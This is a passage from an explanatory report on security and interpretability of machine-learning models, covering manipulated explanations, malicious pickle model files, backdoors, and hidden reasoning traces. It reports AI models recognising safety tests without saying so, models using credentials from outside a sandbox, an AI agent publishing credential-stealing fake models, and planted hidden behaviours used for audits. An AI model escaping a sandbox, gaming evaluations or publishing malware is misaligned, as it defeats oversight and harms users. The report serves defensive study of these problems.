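A dishonest owner can also manipulate gradients, even though they do not depend on invented records. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that someone can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Many classifiers calculate a score for each possible answer, and the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. In the lending model, the lender could give "approve" a score of x1 + 2·x2 − 1 and "refuse" a score of 0, then subtract 2·x2 from both to get x1 − 1 and −2·x2. The difference is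 unchanged, so every applicant gets the same p and the same decision. But the gradient of the "approve" score changes from (1, 2) to (1, 0), which makes savings look irrelevant. An auditor who knows about this can ask for the gradient of p instead, which has not changed.

The person who supplies the input can interfere with the explanation too. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that two nearly identical images with the same predicted label can get very different explanations. Unlike the lending model's gradient, a neural network's gradient varies from input to input, and an image has so many pixels that a tiny change can greatly alter the gradient without altering the label. Their experiments used images, but they expected the same problem in medical and economic uses. In security, an analyst could get a correct alert with a misleading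 explanation.

### Flaws that nobody is looking for

Developers can use explanations to find flaws before an attacker does. McGraw and colleagues mention a model that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Anyone who knew this could change the model's answer by changing the background. A saliency map that highlights the snow makes the flaw obvious, because people recognize snow and know it has nothing to do with the species.

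In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal flaws to people who do not know what to look for. They planted misleading signals in the training data, so they knew what each model had wrongly learned. They then tried explanations that score features, measure a model's reliance on a named concept, or rank training examples by influence. All three types were ineffective when the user did not know about the flaw in advance, especially if the misleading signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations that score features also produced false alarms for models without the flaw.

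Explanations that reveal only suspected flaws are a serious problem for a security check, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can choose one that nobody has thought of. An engineer who has not considered that a model might rely on blur will not ask about it, and may not recognise it in a saliency map that highlights most of the background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown flaws. It also notes that researchers have no generally agreed way to compare explanation methods, which makes this disagreement hard to settle.

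### Why robust models are easier to read

Adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples, has made explanations more readable as a side effect. Engineers repeatedly alter the training images in whatever small way most increases the model's error, and train it to label the altered images correctly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that the gradients of models trained this way followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of ordinary models looked much less meaningful. However, the training also made the models less accurate on unaltered images.

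A simplified version of their argument explains both effects. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs, and the shape of the ears gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. The images also contain 900 faint patterns. Each has an average strength of 0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, but varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless alone. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of only 1/√900, or about 0.033. The typical cat is therefore three standard deviations above zero, so the patterns together give the right answer about 99.9 per cent of the time.

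A model trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the faint patterns. But an attacker can reduce each pattern by 0.2 in a picture of a cat without anyone noticing. This changes the expected average from 0.1 to −0.1, so a model that uses only these patterns is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. Adversarial training pushes the model to rely on the ears instead. The model loses about 5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images, and its gradient now highlights something a person can recognise.

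On this account, the ordinary model's noisy gradient was an accurate explanation of a model that relied on patterns people cannot see. Adversarial training made the explanation readable by changing the model.

Later work mostly supports the link between robustness and readable gradients. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that the link holds for highly robust networks in general, not just those trained on adversarial examples. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers to have readable gradients and found that this made them harder to attack. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that readability peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, and that excessively robust models lost both readability and accuracy.

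The evidence about readability itself is fairly limited. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims about robust models and human vision rest mostly on visualisations, not on experiments with people. The 2023 result comes from a computed measure of similarity, so it does not show that people understood the models better.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* gives another reason to use robust classifiers: their gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because training depends on those gradients. For an auditor, this would matter more than readability. But after robust training, a lender could still subtract the same amount from both scores without changing any probability. The protection can therefore apply at most to the gradients of the probabilities, not to those of the separate scores.

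### Auditing language models from the inside

Slack and colleagues had to design their model to detect a test, but large language models can do this without being designed to. This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, so developers have begun to look inside the model for signs that it has detected one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The method trains two copies of the language model. One learns to turn the model's internal numbers at a given moment into a description in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. Training does not directly reward descriptions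 for being true or easy to understand, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

In one test, the model is told that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 refused on ethical grounds and did not mention a test in its text, but descriptions of its internal numbers included the phrase "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Anthropic looked for such signs in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the descriptions indicated recognition of a test more than 5 per cent of the time, while in most of the 16 the model's own text hardly ever mentioned one. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside a test.

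The problem had grown by November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of them could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But across its testing generally, Mythos 5.2 suggested more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being evaluated, so some of the improvement could come from recognising the test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, and uses interpretability research, outside testing and monitoring during training.

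*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes such practical work over fully explaining how models function. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. The team also investigates incidents, including ones in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason for raising Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low".

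Models with known flaws provide a fairer test of these methods because the right answer is available. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not admit to when asked, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigating these models sometimes benefited from tools that examine a model's internals, but it did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a better result for their own method. Agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model outperformed the alternatives when they could read the descriptions, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

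Internal methods have also tended to look promising at first and then disappoint. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the concepts inside the same model and got different results, and that using such maps for tasks like lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. On this evidence, internal explanations are useful alongside behavioural tests but cannot replace them.

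### When an explanation is evidence

The same SHAP values can be good evidence in one setting and poor in another. If a lender's engineers calculate the values to find a bug, they have nothing to gain from a misleading answer. If the lender sends the values to a regulator who could ban the model, the regulator should not accept them without further checks. In intrusion detection, the analyst may trust the employer that provides the explanation, but the attacker supplies the input and can influence the explanation through it.

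Some explanations are also easier to check than others. An applicant who is told that savings of 0.3 would have been enough can submit an application with savings of 0.3 and see whether it is approved. A statement that savings contributed −0.6 to the score is harder to verify, because the applicant needs to know the model or send it many queries. Queries are a reliable check only if the model treats them like ordinary applications. A regulator can avoid this problem by examining past decisions about real people, or by inspecting the model after confirming that it is the one the lender uses.

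Anthropic both produces the explanations of its models' internals and has a commercial interest in what they show. Its report that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning them is more credible because it casts doubt on the company's own safety results. A report that a model had no hidden aims would need more outside confirmation. Anthropic has released the training code for its method and versions for popular open models, so other researchers can test how well it works in general. To check a particular claim about Claude, however, they would need access to Claude's internals. Publishing those would let anyone attempt white-box attacks, but a developer can show them to a few outside examiners under strict controls, much as a lender can show its trade secrets to a court.

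## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Many developers publish their models' internals so that other people can run and adapt a model instead of training their own. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted about 2.1 million in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The person who made a model file can use it to attack whoever opens it, whereas in model extraction and membership inference the attacker sends inputs to someone else's model.

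### Why researchers used pickle

The lending model is only three numbers, but most models are more than a list of weights. A program that finds names in text also needs a vocabulary, a set of labels, settings and a network assembled from many parts. Python, the language most researchers use, includes a module called pickle that can store almost any such object with one line of code and restore it with another, so researchers don't have to design a file format or even list the parts. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, used pickle in its save function, and so did many libraries built on PyTorch.

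Pickle is so flexible because a pickle file is a small program, a series of instructions that Python carries out when someone loads the file. Most of them create numbers, text and lists, but some import a function by name and call it. The author of a library might specify a function that reads the weights and arranges them in the right shape. But the format does not restrict the choice to functions that rebuild models, so an attacker can specify one that passes commands to the operating system. That function runs with all the rights of the person who loaded the file, before they have used the model.

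Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Attackers have used malicious pickle files on Hugging Face to steal passwords and gain remote control of victims' computers.

### Scanning for known bad content

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on the model's page. Its pickle scanner, PickleScan, reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they import with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Scanning is the easiest defence to introduce because it doesn't stop any legitimate file from loading. It only produces a warning, and users decide how to respond.

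A list of dangerous functions is never complete. When Kellas and colleagues tested another scanner, ModelScan, five malicious files got past it because they used functions not on its list. Others loaded the harmful part from elsewhere while running, so the scanner missed it. They also built two malicious files that evaded leading scanners.

False positives are a bigger problem for most users. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 files from popular new repositories (the folders in which authors publish models). The site had labelled 21 files "unsafe" and about a third "caution". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were adapted versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in images. They use a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name, which is normal when rebuilding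 a model but could also be part of an attack. In a wider test, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan, or about 25 per cent.

If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a scanner with that error rate would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every real attack, and users would soon learn to ignore it. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, works out what each suspicious function would do without running it, then uses a language model to judge whether this is consistent with rebuilding a model. In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged only 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. With one malicious file in 10,000, that would still mean about 70 false alarms per attack. Qin and colleagues also assembled the test files themselves, and an attacker could target the language model by putting a prompt injection in a file.

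### Safetensors, a format without instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors, a format for storing weights, in September 2022. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the format as intentionally simple. A file begins with a short description of each table of numbers, such as its name and size, and the numbers follow. For the lending model, the description would list one table with two weights and another with one constant, and the numbers 1, 2 and −1 would follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker cannot insert a function call.

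It also cannot store most of what pickle can. The vocabulary and settings of the name-finding program have to go into other files, and the user needs software to arrange the numbers into a working network. A standard library contains this software for a well-known design, but the author has to supply it for a new one, so some of the danger moves from the weights file to the accompanying code.

Safetensors was slow to displace pickle. In March 2025, two and a half years after safetensors was released, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. People downloaded these repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month, and the number was still rising. Most of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors and often kept the pickle file for older programs, so the figures don't show how many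 people opened a pickle file.

Pickle is much less common in newer repositories. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 9.3 per cent contained pickle files, although these included repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the earlier survey covered popular repositories of any age and identified pickle by file extension alone. Part of the difference may also reflect a change in what people download, since the companies behind the best-known language models now tend to release them in safer formats.

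### PyTorch's change of default

PyTorch had offered a safer way to load pickle files since 2022, but users had to turn it on. It became the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 according to *Weekly Project News*. The restricted loader still reads pickle files, but accepts only a short list of types and functions, mostly those needed to rebuild tables of numbers and common PyTorch objects. If a file refers to any other type or function, the loader stops with an error. *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's notice of the new default, calls the old one "inherently unsafe" and says users had seen warnings of the change since version 2.4.

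Kellas and colleagues tried 84 malicious files, and the restricted loader blocked them all. They knew of no harmful way to combine the functions the loader permits, but an attacker might still find one.

The restricted loader blocked some legitimate models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4 per cent) contained at least one file that it would block. People downloaded these 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. In a separate test on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, the loader blocked all 95 models from four libraries (flair, which processes text, PyAnnote, which processes speech, and two generations of YOLO) and accepted every model from the other twelve.

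Flair's developers responded by turning the protection off inside their loading function. Anyone who loads a model through flair therefore gets the old, unrestricted behaviour without having chosen it. One flair model, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded over a million times, and Hugging Face's scanner marks it as suspicious. To confirm that it was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review the file's instructions and then the library's source code, which few people will do before trying a model. PyTorch lets users add functions to the permitted list, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe.

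### A separate policy for each library

PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to fit the permitted list to the kind of model being loaded. A flair model needs functions that a YOLO model does not, and neither needs to run operating-system commands. PickleBall analyses the library's source code to find all the parts of a given kind of model, including parts nested inside others, and the functions Python needs to rebuild them. It then puts these on the list and blocks everything else. The policy for flair lets a file refer to 1,186 functions and classes but call only 62 of them.

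The analysis sometimes misses something that a legitimate model needs. When a file refers to a forbidden function, PickleBall therefore substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. This allows many models to load despite containing leftover details from training that nobody will use again.

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on the same files:

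| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, while PyTorch's loader loaded none. PickleBall loaded only 19 of 63 YOLO models, partly because some files refer to the same function by different names. It also blocked two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted. Deriving a policy took about 14 seconds for a typical library, and PickleBall increased model loading time by about 2 per cent.

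A user can still open a file that a scanner such as ModelScan wrongly flags, but has no working model if a loader such as PickleBall wrongly blocks it. The miss rates are uncertain, because existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, and attacks that nobody has detected may be harder to catch. Ordinary users would have trouble with PyTorch's loader less often than the 95 refusals suggest, because the researchers favoured libraries with unusual models. The researchers also had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall's analysis would work.

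### Flags that let a model run its author's code

A new kind of network often needs new code. If researchers invent a different way of representing word order, for example, the weights are useless without the code that implements it. Authors can put this code in the repository next to the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, ignores it unless the user sets the trust_remote_code option to true. With that setting, the library downloads the author's Python files and runs them with the user's full permissions, even if the weights have been converted to safetensors.

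Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent of the total, including those of some prominent models. Their example of how to load DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, turns on the option that allows such code to run.

People mostly switch this option on because the model won't load otherwise. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions of the option and its PyTorch counterpart, and found that many users did not know what they were agreeing to. Some thought they were only allowing the library to read descriptive information about the model. Others confused the option with choosing a particular version of the model. Users who did understand the risk sometimes copied the repository and edited the code themselves, or asked the library's maintainers to add the new design to the official version. Once the design is added, nobody needs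 the option to load it, but someone has to review and maintain the code.

The researchers also ran automated checks on the custom code. One tool reported at least one weakness in 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories that had such code, but most of its findings were minor bad coding practices, and the searches for malware found no clear case. None of the five sharing sites they studied isolated the code from the rest of the user's computer.

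Attackers do use this route. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Anyone who loaded one with the option switched on would run a program that stole their passwords and keys. One fake contained no weights, and the site showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the only victim JFrog found was the agent's own machine.

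Leaving the option off has not always protected users. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, downloaded a model in two steps but asked for permission only in the first. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) explains that an attacker who got code into the second step could run it on the computers of people who had never agreed to it. Hugging Face fixed this in May 2026. A flaw in Transformers had a similar effect through a model's configuration file. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* gives an estimate of 232 million downloads of the affected versions in six months, although an attack worked only if the user had also installed a certain optional package.

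CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a third, milder flaw. Transformers saved an author's code to the user's disk before asking for permission, but did not run it until the user agreed.

PyTorch has a similar option for its own collection of models. Until version 2.11, the default setting showed a warning but still ran code from an untrusted repository. By default, PyTorch now asks for confirmation first, according to the release notes copied in *pypi torch 2.11.0*. But a person who only wants the model to load may confirm without thinking.

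### What a safe file cannot rule out

As loading model files becomes safer, attackers can try to persuade people to run other code instead. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Users who followed its instructions ran a script that was supposed to set up the model but installed a program that stole their data. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated this number to make the model look trustworthy.

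*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the files were in GGUF, a popular data format for running language models on one's own computer. The attacker had added a hidden program to the end of the file, and later altered the text that surrounds each of the user's prompts so that the model would print a command to unpack it. Loading the file does not run the program, so users are harmed only if they follow the model's instructions.

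The weights can also be malicious. Suppose a lender downloads a credit model whose author has trained it to approve anyone who asks to borrow exactly €7,413. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The lender could store the model in safetensors and every scanner would pass it, because the file contains only numbers. Tests on past applications would probably miss the backdoor, since hardly anyone asks for that amount. Explanations would not help much either if they are as poor at revealing unsuspected flaws as Adebayo and colleagues found. PickleBall does not address backdoors, which Kellas and colleagues treat as a separate problem that needs its own defence.

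### How the defaults changed, and who paid

For years, downloads of repositories with pickle files kept rising even though people who shared models had a safe format and plenty of warnings about pickle. Using the safe format meant choosing it, and most people just wanted to share or run a model. By April 2026, safetensors had become the default for sharing models on Hugging Face, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's announcement, and PyTorch was blocking unknown functions by default. For most models, the safe option now takes no extra effort. The low share of pickle in new repositories is consistent with the defaults having caused the change, but doesn't prove it.

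Saltzer and Schroeder had already recommended fail-safe defaults in 1975. Ruohonen's *SoK: The Design Paradigm of Safe and Secure Defaults* reviewed 148 papers on safe or secure defaults and found that engineers in many fields had adopted the idea but often applied it incorrectly. The problem was worst in internet-connected household devices. Only one of the papers was about artificial intelligence.

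The flair case suggests that a secure default can fail if it blocks too much. Under PyTorch's default setting, flair's developers had to either redesign how they saved models or switch off the protection for all their users, and switching it off was much less work. If PickleBall's approach became part of PyTorch, they might not have to choose, but someone would still have to produce a new policy whenever a library changed.

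The change made more work for some people than for others. Hugging Face developed the new format and now shares its upkeep with the PyTorch Foundation. Developers had more to rewrite the more they had used pickle's flexibility, and those who had stored only ordinary tables of numbers had little to do. Users of old models may be worst off, because an author who has stopped maintaining a model may never convert the file. If the restricted loader rejects the file, the user has to find out which functions are safe to permit, load it without protection (preferably on an isolated computer), or find another model.

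People keep adding pickle files even to models that started out in a safe format. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. A text file could hold most of these settings, and the model can run without them.

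## Reasoning text shown to users

DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that people share with these extra files, is a reasoning model. It writes out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, that resemble a person's rough working. If a shopkeeper asks such a model for the pre-tax price of an item that costs €120 including 20 per cent tax, it might first write that the €120 already includes the tax, then divide 120 by 1.2 to get 100, and check that adding 20 per cent to 100 gives 120. It then answers "€100".

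A provider can show a model's reasoning text in full, summarise it or hide it. The lender faces a similar choice about explaining refusals, but here the model writes the explanation itself before it answers. The text can help users check the answer, but a competitor can also use it to train another model.

### What providers show

OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, when it released an early version in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that it did not want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought" and had also weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the reasoning. Willison interprets this to mean that OpenAI wanted the model to work out how to follow its rules without showing users intermediate steps that break them, and wanted to stop other companies from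 training on the text. As a developer who builds on such models, he was unhappy with the decision. Companies that develop models also read the reasoning text to oversee them, so whether to keep it legible to the company is a separate choice from whether to show it to users.

DeepSeek, by contrast, showed R1's reasoning in full in January 2025. Many AI researchers preferred this, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025). In February, OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning. Until then, users had seen only summaries, which were sometimes wrong.

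By late 2026, the largest American providers had settled on showing users summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models all do this. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, its users normally see the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, still show the full reasoning. *What Is Reasoning* notes that their traces can be long and confusing, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the answer. A summary may well be easier to use for someone who only wants a simple answer, such as the price before tax.

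### What readers can learn from it

The full text is more useful when the model makes a mistake. If the model answers "€96", the shopkeeper may not notice the error. But if the trace shows that 20 per cent of 120 is 24 and that 120 minus 24 is 96, she can see that the model calculated the tax on the wrong amount. A summary stating only that the model removed the tax would hide this. The full text can also show that the model misread the request, for example by treating €120 as the price before tax, so that she can correct it.

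Errors of this kind matter more when a model carries out a long task alone. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so seeing it can allow someone to stop the process before it does damage. He admits that the text is not always reliable. He bases his argument on practical experience and does not measure how many mistakes people catch.

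Sensible steps may also lead the shopkeeper to trust an answer. That trust is justified only if the text describes how the model really reached the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested one aspect of it by adding cues to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favours answer D. When a cue influenced DeepSeek-R1's answer, its reasoning described the influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

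That is a large improvement, but many influences still go unmentioned. Suppose a cue sways 100 answers out of 1,000. At R1's rate, the reasoning would mention the cue in 59 of them, leaving 41 swayed answers among the other 941. A reader who sees no mention of the cue would still face about a 4 per cent chance that it swayed the answer, down from 10 per cent.

The average may also hide large differences between kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but reported fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If this pattern holds elsewhere, it could mislead a shopkeeper who mentions that she thinks the answer is €100, because the model's working would look like independent confirmation even if her remark had produced the answer.

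Planted hints are somewhat artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model answers "yes" to two contradictory questions and gives a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but still not entirely faithful.

Unfaithful text can still help people find errors. If the trace contains a wrong calculation, the shopkeeper has a reason to check the answer even if the model reached it some other way. A trace without visible mistakes is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

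### Training one model on another's reasoning

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It has many legitimate uses. Developers distil their own models into smaller or more specialised versions, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Distillation becomes a security problem when a competitor does it without permission. It copies a model's abilities using only the model's text, unlike attacks that calculate parameters from confidence scores.

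Reasoning text is especially good training data because it contains information that the answer leaves out. A student trained only on the answer "€100" has to guess the method. If the training data also explain that the price includes tax and must therefore be divided by 1.2, the student can learn to handle other prices and tax rates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists the use of reasoning text among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. It also warns that a student can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a copy of a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks could provide that help.

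Distillation can save the student's developer effort even if it is only the first stage of training. A common second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to problems with checkable answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. In mathematics tests by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. Distillation increased the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. The experiments that combined the two stages used small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit for a leading model is uncertain.

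### Reports of copying on a large scale

The best-known accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic claims that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

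Some of these prompts did not need access to Claude's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, so the reasoning appeared in an ordinary answer. Teachers make similar requests when they ask Claude to explain a solution for a class, so a provider cannot block all such requests without making the model much less useful.

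Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and uses the report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

Other evidence supports the claim that such campaigns exist. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies are a separate source but not a neutral one, since they present the campaigns as a threat to American technological leadership.

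OpenAI also reported a campaign to extract hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI recorded 16,000 attempts by more than 4,000 users over two days in July 2026, and it linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. The company did not say how many attempts succeeded. Independent researchers had found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which shows that extraction was possible but does not identify who had used the weakness.

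The accused companies dispute parts of this. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier allegations against DeepSeek drew a published rebuttal before resurfacing. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that later accusations relied largely on anonymous sources and that nobody had independently published server logs or training data to support them. Large-scale distillation attempts still seem likely, but it is much less certain how much they contributed to any particular Chinese model.

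### How much a summary protects

A summary withholds detailed steps, so it ought to be worse training data than the full text. OpenAI tested this on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks by training one student model on a teacher model's exact reasoning and another on what customers normally see, including summaries. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, that student stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the other did better with less. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of dangerous cyber skills.

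Javaheri and colleagues found even less protection in their mathematics tests. They used a weak model to expand summaries and final answers into plausible full reasoning, which had to teach the student a useful method but did not have to match the teacher's hidden text. A student trained on expanded summaries did worse immediately after distillation than one trained on the originals, but the gap had essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning.

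Summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results. The attack also worked on Gemini Flash 3.6, though there were no full traces for comparison. All these tests used small student models and mathematics problems, so they may not predict what happens when a large company copies a model for long programming tasks. But they suggest that a summary detailed enough to explain a solution is often detailed enough for a student model to learn from.

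Summaries can also protect the customer. Javaheri and colleagues report that summaries prevent models from revealing passwords and access keys that appear in the full reasoning. The shopkeeper whose model answered "€96" is still worse off, because a summary makes the faulty step harder to find, and she may not know whether the summary is accurate.

### Encrypted reasoning passed back by developers

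Hiding the reasoning creates a problem in long conversations, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. Providers solve this by sending the reasoning to the developer's program in encrypted form. The program cannot read it but sends it back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. The provider therefore doesn't have to store the conversation.

The encryption did not fully protect the text, because the model could still read it. The independent researchers found that a weaker model could write out the contents of a block in plain text when given one from a stronger model by the same provider. The providers have since fixed this weakness, and they now restrict where a block can be used and what a developer may change around it.

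For some accounts, Anthropic now returns an error if a developer has edited any message, instruction or tool description that came before a reasoning block. Developers can choose to have the blocks removed instead, but the model then answers without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI automatically discards reasoning that follows an edited message. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it.

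In OpenAI's own tests, these changes and other new safeguards cut the average success rate of attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKDiario. These figures measure how well OpenAI protects the exact text, not whether competitors can still learn from summaries.

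When providers encrypt a model's reasoning, honest developers lose some control over their own conversations. If a program shortens old messages to save money, it may cause an error, or the model may lose its earlier reasoning. A company that moves a half-finished task to another provider's model has to leave the encrypted reasoning behind. The developer Goedecke complains that OpenAI's reasoning models also perform worse through its older, simpler interface, because that interface cannot carry the hidden reasoning from one request to the next. He thinks OpenAI should have described its newer interface as a workaround for secrecy, not as an easier way to use the models.

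O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what went wrong in a complicated task. The model can use encrypted reasoning to continue such a task, but the customer can't read it to investigate a failure.

### Account checks and filters

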